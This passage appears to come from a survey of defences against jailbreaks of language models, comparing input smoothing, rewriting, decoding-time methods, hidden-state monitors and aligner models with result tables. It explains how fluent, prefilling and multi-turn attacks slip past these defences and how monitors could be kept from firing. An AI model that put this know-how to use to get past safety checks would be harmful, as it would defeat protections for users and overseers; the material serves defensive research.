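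With few copies of the prompt, altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than altering fewer. The model had often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words, and the phrase-matching judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained no listed refusal phrase.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A language model can rewrite a prompt without making it harder to read. Jain and colleagues proposed the simplest such defence, paraphrasing, in 2023 alongside their perplexity filter. A second language model restates the user's message, and the protected model answers only the restatement. A gibberish string has no obvious paraphrase, so it is unlikely to survive unchanged.

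*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) combines rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote. It uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The protected model, which can also do the rewriting, answers each rewritten copy. A judge then labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the software returns one that agrees with the majority.

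Different rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting spelling changes much of a GCG string but almost nothing in a fluent attack. Summarising may remove the framing that made a fluent attack work, but it may also drop details from a harmless request. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refused an attack and when it answered a harmless prompt correctly. The network mostly chose summarising and reformatting for attacks, and lighter edits for harmless prompts.

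The next table shows their results on Vicuna, in percentages. "Reused" means they generated the PAIR prompts against the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. "Adaptive" means PAIR attacked the defended model directly. The last column gives the share of answers to ordinary instructions that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's.

| Defence | PAIR success, reused | PAIR success, adaptive | Preferred answers |
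|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 86.9 |
| Paraphrase by a second model | 36 | 70 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM (swap) | 46 | 48 | 58.7 |
| Summarising only, with vote | 28 | 38 | 63.1 |
| Random choice among the seven, with vote | 44 | 58 | 68.2 |
| Trained choice among the seven, with vote | 20 | 34 | 84.4 |

The paraphrase defence stopped nearly two thirds of the reused prompts, but in the adaptive test, where PAIR could revise its prompts against the defence, the success rate was close to that of the undefended model. The trained version of Semantic Smoothing held up better and hardly lowered the quality of ordinary answers. However, it beat plain summarising in the adaptive test by only four percentage points, or two of the 50 harmful goals. Its training data also included PAIR and GCG prompts, though not the ones in the test. The training data did not include a third attack, which automatically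 refines hand-written jailbreaks, and that attack's adaptive success rate fell from 90% to 42%.

Ji and colleagues also used the rewrites to study what GCG strings mean to a model. They read 100 of Vicuna's paraphrases of GCG prompts. In 17, Vicuna had dropped the string, and in the other 83 it had turned the string into a readable instruction that resembled the framing in fluent attacks. People shown an answer and two such paraphrases picked the matching one 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So some of these strings probably have a meaning that the model can interpret, and if so, a rewrite that preserves meaning can also preserve part of the attack.

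A later test casts doubt on how well the method protects against an attacker who can try several attacks. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both text and images against eleven attacks that hide a request in an encoding or an image. When they raised Semantic Smoothing's budget of alterations from five to ten, the average success rate per attack fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of goals that at least one attack reached rose from 81% to 83%. With 100 goals, a rise of two is well within chance. The size of the share matters more than the rise, because without any defence it was 89% on one model and 94% on the other. However, encoded requests differ in kind from fluent attacks, and Ji and colleagues did not design the method for images.

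### Masking words and filling them in

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes Self-Denoised Smoothing, which replaces a random share of the prompt's words with a mask symbol and has the language model fill the gaps. It repeats this with several random masks, passes each completed text to the model and combines the results by vote. If a mask hides words or odd tokens that an attack depends on, the model will probably replace them with more ordinary ones.

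Masking few words leaves much of the attack in place, but masking many leaves the model too little text to recover the original meaning. The 2023 paper calculates formal guarantees for labelling texts, such as deciding the topic of a news article, when an attacker has replaced a limited number of words, but these guarantees do not cover jailbreaks.

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) also tested the method on jailbreaks, altering 5% to 30% of each prompt. It first tried prompts that had worked on undefended Vicuna against the defended model, then ran attacks directly against the defence. These tests used GCG and PAIR, according to Pratap and colleagues. Protection kept improving as the share of altered text rose, but not with two smoothing methods that lacked the filling-in step. That step could weaken the defence against fluent attacks,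 because the model may be able to restore the masked words from the surrounding text.

### Guessing the prompt from the answer

The methods so far start from text that the attacker wrote, and some of the attack may survive any alteration. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) starts from the model's answer instead:

1. The protected model drafts an answer to the user's prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the software returns it.
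2. Otherwise, a language model reads only the draft and guesses a prompt that could have led to it.
3. The protected model answers the guessed prompt.
4. If it refuses the guessed prompt, the software sends the user a refusal. If not, the user receives the original draft.

If an attack succeeds and the draft contains harmful instructions, the guessed prompt will probably be a plain request for them, without the string or framing that got past the safety training, and the protected model may refuse it. The attacker can influence the guess only through the draft. The method needs two more model calls for each answered message, but no vote or separate classifier. It works only if the protected model refuses the plain request, and it can block a harmless answer if the guessed prompt sounds more harmful than the real one.

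Backtranslation would probably not stop the office worker trying to find out where her surprise party will be. The last answer is the name of a restaurant that closes to the public on Friday, so the most natural guess at the prompt is a question about restaurants. Paraphrasing or garbling her last message would not help either, because every readable version would still be the same harmless question.

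Operators can also leave the user's message intact and add text around it. A self-reminder is an instruction, placed before or after the message, to answer responsibly. A related method adds examples of harmful requests and refusals. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, such examples lowered PAIR's adaptive success rate only from 76% to 58%. The effect on ordinary answers varied widely between models. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred fell by 1.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, but from 90.4% to 16.2% on Llama 2. A short addition to the prompt can thus harm normal use more than a vote over several rewrites, and an operator would need to test it on each model.

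### An audit with fluent attacks on newer models

In an August 2026 preprint audit, Pratap and colleagues asked whether these defences still help when an attack contains no odd string. They ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. All 100 single-turn prompts were fluent. Most came from more than 40 public sources, such as forums, code repositories and academic papers, and the team wrote some itself. A guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers, and three people checked a subset.

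The tests covered SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of characters swapped, Semantic Smoothing with seven rewrites, Self-Denoised Smoothing with seven copies and 30% of the prompt masked, Erase-and-Check at three depths, and a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
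|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 16.00 | 10.66 | 13.16 | 11.53 |

No defence lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points, and two raised it. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the rate was higher than without the defence. Of the 3,000 records in which the perplexity score never crossed the threshold, 346 were successful jailbreaks.

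Pratap and colleagues trace these results to the assumption behind each defence, and say they wrote down their predictions before looking at the data. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check assume locality, meaning that the adversarial part is confined to a limited stretch of text. In a fluent attack, the adversarial part covers nearly the whole prompt, and swapping a few letters rarely changes what a paragraph means. In SmoothLLM's formula, $k$ is then larger than the number of altered characters, and $\alpha$ is close to zero.

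The two rewriting methods assume that a rewrite can remove the attack while keeping the user's meaning. If the attack lies in the meaning, a faithful rewrite preserves it. Filling in masked words has the same problem, since the most fluent completion of a partly hidden attack may be the attack itself. Perplexity filtering assumes that attacks differ statistically from ordinary text. Pratap and colleagues tested a conversation monitor on multi-turn attacks and put its failure in the same category.

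### How much the audit can support

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so on these models a defence could only raise the mean or leave it unchanged. These four models account for seven of the 11 combinations that got worse. On the other two, Granite and Phi-4, six of the ten combinations improved and four got worse. The means therefore depend mostly on Granite and Phi-4, and results on those two often moved in opposite directions. For example, Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the success rate on Granite and raised it by half on Phi-4.

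Five of the 11 increases come from Erase-and-Check and a perplexity filter, including DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check. Both defences either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so they can't cause a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The likely causes are random variation between runs, errors by the judge, or differences in the set-up. A separate rule based on token counts filtered 803 of the perplexity records, which may explain part of Phi-4's fall from 24% to 11% but can't explain Gemma's rise from 0% to 5%.

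This weakens the audit's most striking result, the rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues report a $p$-value of about 0.03 for it but did not correct for multiple comparisons. Among 30 combinations, one or two would reach that level by chance even if no defence had any effect. They suggest that character noise disrupts the patterns that trigger a refusal in a weakly protected model. The vote could also explain the rise, because it increases the success rate of an attack that already works more than half the time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring how often each prompt works on a single altered copy and on a single unaltered one.

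The fall on Granite from 56% to 28% with Self-Denoised Smoothing has much stronger statistical support ($p < 0.001$). This drop does not fit well with the claim that filling in the gaps simply rebuilds the attack, although Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the framing to help. The reported rates exclude the 43 of 600 runs with this defence that ended in errors.

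The explanation for Semantic Smoothing is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which rewriting more than halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna even though PAIR writes fluent prompts. Rewrites are not perfectly faithful, and a summary can drop the framing while keeping the request. In the 2024 test, PAIR succeeded 58% of the time when rewrites were selected at random and 34% when a trained network selected them. The audit's description of its set-up includes seven meaning-preserving rewrites but no training of the selection network, so its result may apply to a simpler version of the method. The audit also used different models and prompts.

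The prompts were not designed to defeat any particular defence, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest. The audit also did not measure over-refusal for the single-turn defences, so it can't show whether the small improvements came from recognising attacks or from refusing more often in general. It also can't show how much SmoothLLM's altered characters make these newer models less useful to their users.

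The differences between models are much larger than these uncertainties. On these 100 prompts, Granite and Phi-4 still answered at least 11% of the attacks under each of the five defences, whereas the other four models answered none even without a defence. Choosing one of those four models therefore protected better than adding any of the defences to Granite or Phi-4. However, the ranking of the models changed when the same team spread the harmful aim over several messages.

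## Safety interventions during decoding (2024 to 2026)

Decoding-time defences work on the answer as the protected model generates it, rather than on the attacker's text as filters and rewrites do. Some decoding-time defences change next-token probabilities to make a refusal more likely, and others monitor the model's internal state and stop an answer that is turning harmful.

### Why the first words matter

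The model derives its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(x \mid x_{<n}) = \frac{e^{f(x \mid x_{<n})}}{\sum_{v} e^{f(v \mid x_{<n})}}.$$

Here $f$ is the logit and $x_{<n}$ is all the text so far, both the conversation and the part of the answer the model has already written. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens. The chosen token then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities.

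An early token affects all the later ones. Suppose a model complies 95% of the time after an opening such as "Sure" and 5% of the time after an apology. If 90% of its answers to some prompt open with "Sure" and the rest with an apology, it complies 86% of the time. Reducing the share of "Sure" openings to 10% lowers compliance to 14%, even though the rest of the model's behaviour is the same.

Several research groups have found that safety-trained models refuse mainly by opening with a few typical words, and tend to continue with harmful content if the answer starts differently. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) summarise this finding as "shallow safety alignment" in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. In their own tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 complied with none of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set when asked directly. Under a prefilling attack, which starts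 the model's answer with harmful text that the model did not choose, ten tokens were enough to make it produce harmful answers to 33% of the same requests. For Vicuna, the rate rose from 10% to 68%. GCG exploits the same weakness by searching for strings that make an affirmative opening likely.

Part of a safety-trained model's tendency to open with a refusal is independent of the question. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training had raised the logits of refusal words even for prompts made of random tokens. Their correction estimates this bias at each position in the answer and subtracts it during generation. In their tests, it made the models more helpful while keeping them safe. Most decoding-time defences instead try to make refusals more likely when a request is harmful.

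### How SafeDecoding works

The best-known of these defences is *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, February 2024). The paper examined the probabilities for Vicuna's first token under a GCG attack. "Sure" was far ahead, but typical first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry", "I" and "As", were still among the top candidates, so a defence could try to raise their probability.

SafeDecoding chooses which tokens to make more likely by comparing the protected model with an expert, a copy trained to refuse more readily. Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave the protected model 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, collected two answers to each, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They then trained the copy on the remaining pairs of requests and refusals, at most 72 in total. The training took less than a minute because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and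 leaves the original ones unchanged. They avoided public collections of refusals because these would have changed the expert's usual wording, and the two models might then have had few sensible first words in common.

When a user sends a message, both models read it and compute probabilities for the next token. The software first builds a set of candidates that both models rank highly. Let $\mathcal{V}_n^k$ be the protected model's top $k$ tokens at step $n$, and $\mathcal{V}_n'^k$ the expert's. The candidate set is

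$$\mathcal{V}_n^{(c)} = \mathcal{V}_n^k \cap \mathcal{V}_n'^k \quad \text{for the smallest } k \text{ that gives at least } c \text{ tokens.}$$

Suppose the protected model's ranking starts with "Sure", "Here", "I", "Of", and the expert's with "I", "Sorry", "As", "Sure". With $c = 2$, the models' top two tokens don't overlap, and their top three share only "I". Their top four share "I" and "Sure", so these two become the candidates. Using only tokens that appear in both lists is meant to keep the protected model's fluency and the expert's refusals.

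The software then gives each candidate a new value:

$$P_n(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the protected model's own probability, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the expert's. An $\alpha$ above 1 moves the value past the expert's, further from the protected model's.

SafeDecoding does this only for the first $m$ tokens of the answer. The protected model then continues alone with ordinary decoding. If the first tokens begin a refusal, the model usually finishes it. Stopping early saves computation and makes the expert less likely to turn ordinary answers into refusals. The published settings are $m = 2$, $c = 5$ and $\alpha = 3$. In tests on Vicuna, raising each setting improved protection until it levelled off at about $m = 2$, $c = 7$ and $\alpha = 3$.

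### What the formula does to "Sure"

Suppose an attack has raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.80 in the protected model, while the expert gives it 0.05. For "I", the start of a refusal, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. With $\alpha = 3$, the new values are

$$\text{"Sure"}: 0.80 + 3(0.05 - 0.80) = -1.45, \qquad \text{"I"}: 0.10 + 3(0.90 - 0.10) = 2.50.$$

Neither value can be a probability, since one is negative and the other is greater than one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues say only that they normalise the values to add up to one. Dividing by the total would do that, but "Sure" would still be negative, at −1.38 if "Sure" and "I" were the only candidates. Wang, Zhu and Cheng mention softmax as one way to normalise the values, which gives about 98% for "I" and 2% for "Sure".

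However, softmax has a side effect on harmless questions. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.90 and each of the other four candidates 0.02. The formula leaves these values unchanged, but softmax lowers the first token to about 38% and raises each of the others to about 16%. An operator who samples from this distribution would often get a strange first word. The published tests mainly used greedy decoding, which picks the token with the largest value. That token is "I" in the first example and the 0.90 token in the second, however the software normalises the values. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues tried sampling instead, the attack success rate rose slightly as they allowed less likely tokens.

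The formula also shows why $\alpha = 3$ is a strong setting. Let $d$ be the refusal word's probability minus that of "Sure" in the protected model, and $d'$ the same difference in the expert. After the adjustment, the difference is $d + \alpha(d' - d)$. With $\alpha = 3$, it is positive whenever

$$d' > \tfrac{2}{3}\,d.$$

In the example, $d$ is −0.70, so the refusal word is chosen if $d'$ is above about −0.47. An expert that gives "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.25 would comply if it answered alone, but the combined values are 0.50 for "Sure" and 0.55 for "I", so the answer opens with a refusal.

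This may be why SafeDecoding stopped more attacks than the expert alone. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against SafeDecoding. The same property could cause over-refusal, because a harmless question can end in a refusal even if it makes the expert only moderately more likely to refuse.

### Results on models from 2023

The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, so the figures are now out of date. Among the attacks in the table, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to improve hand-written jailbreaks, and DeepInception is a ready-made template in ordinary language. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, as measured by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases.

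| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | 88 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Three of the four attacks are fluent, and SafeDecoding stopped them about as well as it stopped GCG. SafeDecoding depends only on whether the expert model is still likely to refuse when given the attack prompt, whereas a perplexity filter depends on the prompt containing odd text.

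A phrase-matching judge could exaggerate the success of a defence that works by changing the first two tokens, because it counts an apology followed by harmful content as a refusal. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that 31 of 250 answers first refused and then complied. They also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. For Vicuna, the average ratings were 1.22 or less, which agrees with the table. For another model, Guanaco, SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average rating was still 2.54. If the other 98% of answers had all been rated 1, the average could not have exceeded 1.08.

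Wang, Zhu and Cheng later repeated some of the Vicuna tests with a language model as judge. SafeDecoding reduced PAIR's success rate from 80% to 4%, GCG's from 86% to 0% and DeepInception's from 58% to 0%. The Vicuna results are therefore unlikely to be mainly an effect of phrase matching. Neither team reported an adaptive attack on SafeDecoding. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suggested that randomly varying $\alpha$ and $m$ might hinder such an attack, but left this for later work.

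SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training. With the defence, Dolphin still complied with 66% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench, down from 90% without it, and DeepInception's success rate stayed at 100%. This may be because a model that rarely refuses does not rank any refusal word high enough to enter the candidate set, in which case SafeDecoding would be least useful for the models most likely to comply with harmful requests.

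In the original tests, the defence made responses on harmless tasks only slightly worse and slower. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied instructions on a scale of 1 to 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The expert model alone scored only 3.46 on Vicuna because it refused many harmless prompts. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

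These tests contained few questions that merely sound dangerous. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested Llama 2 on XSTest and found that SafeDecoding raised over-refusal from 20% to 28% as judged by a language model, and from 27% to 66% as measured by phrase matching. At least 37% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but still helped the user. An apology before a useful answer is a smaller problem than a refusal, but it would still annoy people who ask harmless questions. Vicuna's score on a set of school mathematics problems also fell with SafeDecoding, from 24.6% to 15.5%.

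### When the two models agree

SafeDecoding adds $\alpha\,(p_{\text{expert}} - p)$ to each token's probability, so the adjustment is proportional to the difference between the expert's probability and the protected model's. This difference can be large for a recognisably harmful request, but may be almost zero for a message that looks harmless.

Suppose the most natural first word of an answer has a probability of 0.70 in the protected model and 0.68 in the expert. With $\alpha = 3$, its value becomes

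$$0.70 + 3(0.68 - 0.70) = 0.64.$$

If "I" has a probability of 0.02 in the protected model and 0.04 in the expert, its value rises only to 0.08, so greedy decoding still picks the natural first word, as it would without the defence.

The office worker's last question, about which restaurants are closed to the public on Friday evening, would probably produce numbers like these. Both models process the earlier questions too, so SafeDecoding uses more information than a filter that checks only the latest message. But the expert was trained to refuse on at most 72 examples, each a single harmful request. None was a harmless question that should be refused because of what came before it.

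This is an inference from the formula and the training data, not a measured result. An expert trained on whole conversations might differ more from the protected model at the decisive turn, and the formula would amplify that difference.

### A small expert that checks the whole answer

SafeDecoding intervenes only on the first two tokens, so it cannot correct an answer that becomes harmful later. It also needs an expert as large as the protected model. Wang, Zhu and Cheng addressed both problems with Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), which uses a much smaller expert and keeps it running until the answer is complete.

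The expert, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), is trained to return to a refusal even when the answer already has a harmful opening. It also speeds up generation through speculative sampling, in which it drafts three tokens and the large model checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. If a drafted token doesn't match the final choice, the software discards the rest of the draft and starts again from there.

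SSD chooses each token with SafeDecoding's formula, using TinyLlama as the expert. Simply substituting TinyLlama in SafeDecoding did not work well. A large $\alpha$ made the answers worse, because TinyLlama is a weaker model, and a small $\alpha$ gave too little protection. SSD therefore switches between two modes, depending on how often the drafted tokens are accepted. For every block of seven tokens, it computes a match ratio,

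$$\beta = \frac{\text{drafted tokens that the combined distribution accepts}}{7}.$$

A harmless question usually gives a high ratio, because both models would answer it in similar ways. When the ratio is high, SSD takes its candidates from the tokens that both models rank highly. If the large model's favourite tokens are missing from that set, SSD uses the large model's own top tokens instead, so that TinyLlama cannot veto a good answer. When the ratio is low, SSD assumes that the request may be harmful and takes the top ten tokens of either model as candidates. A refusal word can then win even if the large model ranks it very low. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two modes the wrong way round.)

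On Llama 2, $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the first mode and 0.8 in the second. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the formula is a weighted average of two probabilities, so it produces no negative values. On Vicuna, $\alpha$ is 2 in the second mode, so negative values can occur again.

The next table shows the percentage of prefilling attacks that succeeded when the answer already had 20 tokens of harmful text.

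| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 34 | 35 | 6 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 32 | 31 | 5 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 69 | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50 | Not tested | 6 |

SafeDecoding had practically no effect. Its expert model was trained on refusals at the start of an answer, so it had no examples of stopping partway through. SSD reduced the attack success rate on all four models, although the newest, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. For Llama 3.1, the expert was the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, because the two models must share a vocabulary.

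SSD also caused less over-refusal. Llama 2's rate on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, according to the language-model judge. Compared with no defence, SSD cut the time per token by 11% on the smaller Llama 2 and 29% on the larger one. But on Vicuna, SSD stopped fewer ordinary jailbreaks than SafeDecoding. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against SSD and 4% against SafeDecoding, and GCG succeeded 10% and 0% of the time. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. The weaker expert also lowered mathematics scores, from 32.3% to 26.5% on the larger Llama 2 and from 81.8% to 75.2% on Llama 3.1.

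Like SafeDecoding, SSD relies on a difference between two models. A harmless-looking last message would probably give a high match ratio, which would keep SSD in its more permissive mode. SSD keeps measuring throughout the answer, so it has more opportunities to react, but only if the answer becomes something the small expert would refuse to continue.

### Scoring tokens and monitoring hidden states

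A defence can also judge the answer directly instead of comparing two models. ShieldHead, a 2025 method, adds a small classifier, called a safety head, to the protected model's output layer. According to *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it scores the safety of the candidate tokens at each step and removes the riskiest ones. The developer has to train the head on labelled data. Liu and colleagues object that such methods judge each step separately, whereas the harmful meaning of an answer often builds up over many tokens.

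TrajGuard, Liu and colleagues' own method, tracks this build-up in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers with which each layer represents a token and its context. They compared the hidden states for harmless instructions, harmful instructions and jailbreaks. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the states often still resembled those for harmless prompts, but they moved towards the region typical of harmful instructions as the model wrote its harmful answer. The shift took more than 37 tokens on average on Llama 2 and happened almost immediately on Vicuna.

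To locate the two regions, they used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each of eight layers, they calculated the centre $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of each group. While the model generates an answer, TrajGuard measures how far the current state $z$ is from each centre, taking the spread into account:

$$d_{\mathcal{C}}(z) = (z - \mu_{\mathcal{C}})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\mathcal{C}}^{-1}\,(z - \mu_{\mathcal{C}}), \qquad r = d_{\text{harmless}}(z) - d_{\text{harmful}}(z).$$

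The risk score $r$ is positive when the state is closer to the harmful centre. As a simplified example, let $z$ be a single number, with the harmless centre at 0, the harmful centre at 4 and a variance of 1 for both. At $z = 1$, the score is $1 - 9 = -8$. At $z = 3$, it is $9 - 1 = 8$.

Single tokens can give misleading scores, so TrajGuard averages over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It combines the result with the previous score so that the score changes gradually. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses, and a language model reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and labels them safe or unsafe. In the main tests, the protected model did this labelling itself. TrajGuard ends the answer if the label is unsafe; otherwise, it resets the score and generation continues.

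Liu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released before 2025. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent. They used Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier, to filter prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard on prompts | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral | 75 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 75 | 8 | 5 |

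The judge, GPT-4o, counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest of five harmfulness scores, so these rates exclude partly harmful answers. TrajGuard was weakest against encoded requests and DeepInception, which succeeded up to 19% of the time. One of the twelve attacks was multi-turn, and it succeeded 5% to 14% of the time against TrajGuard.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard favours TrajGuard, because Qwen3Guard checked only the prompt, while TrajGuard could also use the answer. A fairer comparison would be with TrajGuard's own language-model check, run at regular intervals without the hidden states. Liu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna, checking every 40 tokens. It raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, as the full method did, but added 750 milliseconds per answer rather than 190. They did not report how many attacks the regular checks stopped. Using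 the hidden states clearly reduces the delay, but these tests cannot show whether it also makes monitoring more accurate.

TrajGuard needs its language-model check, because relying on hidden states alone raised the false-alarm rate by 18.4 percentage points. The check ran about six times per 100 prompts on ordinary instructions, but 47 times per 100 on XSTest. On that test, Vicuna's over-refusal rate rose by 1.5 percentage points from a base of 37%.

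TrajGuard usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 to stop the DeepInception attack. An operator who displays answers as the model writes them would already have shown that text to the user. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence might find prompts that keep the score low.

TrajGuard should be most likely to detect a multi-turn attack when one of the answers is harmful by itself. If the last answer is only the name of a restaurant, its hidden states may never move far from the harmless region. These states do contain information about the earlier turns, but the reference regions come from separate instructions, so there is no particular reason to expect a harmful combination of harmless questions to fall in the harmful region.

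### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and this reasoning usually restates the request first and addresses how to respond only later. The first tokens therefore indicate much less about whether the model will comply than "Sure" or "I'm sorry" would. If a model begins almost every response with "Okay, so", the expert and the protected model will both predict these tokens, and SafeDecoding will have finished before the reasoning reaches the choice between compliance and refusal.

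In *Reasoning Guard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SafeDecoding with its published settings on two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They called the defence "largely ineffective" and attributed this to the early restatement of the request. They tested it on two lists of plain harmful requests and against four jailbreak attacks. The table shows the average percentage of harmful outputs, first in the reasoning and then in the final answer.

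| Defence | R1-Qwen-7B, reasoning | R1-Qwen-7B, answer | R1-Llama-8B, reasoning | R1-Llama-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 46.4 | 26.1 | 41.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.5 | 37.7 | 26.6 | 41.8 |
| Self-reminder | 8.4 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| ReasoningGuard | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

SafeDecoding made no difference to the final answers of R1-Llama-8B. On R1-Qwen-7B, harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests rose from 32% to 40%, while the success rate of an attack with encoded requests fell from 46% to 26%. Each test used only about 50 prompts, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A simple self-reminder worked better on both models. The tests do not show whether SafeDecoding would do better if it acted on the first words of the final answer, after the reasoning.

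ReasoningGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) intervenes after the model restates the request. It monitors attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A token that receives unusually high attention from later tokens often marks the point where the restatement ends and the reasoning starts. ReasoningGuard inserts a short reminder there, which prompts the model to consider whether it should answer. It then generates ten continuations up to the next such point and keeps the one that gives the most attention to the reminder.

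The position of the reminder mattered a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared three positions on R1-Llama-8B, measuring how often the model's final answers complied with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and how well they distinguished safe from unsafe questions on XSTest, scored from 0 to 1. With the reminder at the very beginning, the model complied with 24% of the harmful requests but scored only 0.56 on XSTest because it refused too many safe questions. With the reminder after the first sentence of reasoning, it scored 0.84 but complied with 45% of the harmful requests. With the reminder at the point chosen by attention, it complied with 16% and scored 0.81.

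Generation took 5% longer per token on R1-Qwen-7B and 9% longer on R1-Llama-8B. The effect on ordinary reasoning varied. On competition mathematics problems, R1-Qwen-7B's score fell from 92.9% to 84.5%, while R1-Llama-8B's rose from 85.5% to 86.4%. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Qwen-7B stayed at 53%, but R1-Llama-8B dropped from 52% to 44%.

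## Separate aligner models that correct answers (2024 to 2026)

Unlike most decoding-time defences, an aligner model needs no access to the protected model's internals. It reads the user's question and the finished draft, then writes the answer that the user receives. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, introduced the best-known model of this kind in February 2024. (They are not the team behind Semantic Smoothing, whose first author is also called Ji.)

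### Correcting instead of blocking

Suppose a user asks how to get a slice of bread out of a toaster, and the protected model drafts, "Pull it out with a metal fork." An output filter can only pass or block this answer. An aligner could replace it with safe advice that still solves the user's problem, such as "Unplug the toaster and let it cool, then turn it upside down and shake it gently." If the draft had already given this advice, the aligner should copy it unchanged.

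False alarms also do less harm when a model corrects answers instead of blocking them. If an aligner wrongly flags a harmless answer, the user may still get the same answer with an unnecessary warning, whereas a filter would leave the user with nothing.

However, users may not notice a bad correction, whereas they can easily recognise a refusal. The aligner might remove the fork from the advice but fail to mention the plug, or replace a correct fact with a wrong one. It also doesn't flag attacks, so an operator who wants to count them has to compare each draft with its correction. Xu and colleagues nevertheless group revising and blocking together as defences that act on a finished answer.

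### How Aligner learns to correct

Each training example consists of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. The aligner, written $\mu_\phi$, learns to make the correction probable given the other two:

$$\min_{\phi}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_o,\,y_c)}\big[\log \mu_{\phi}(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big].$$

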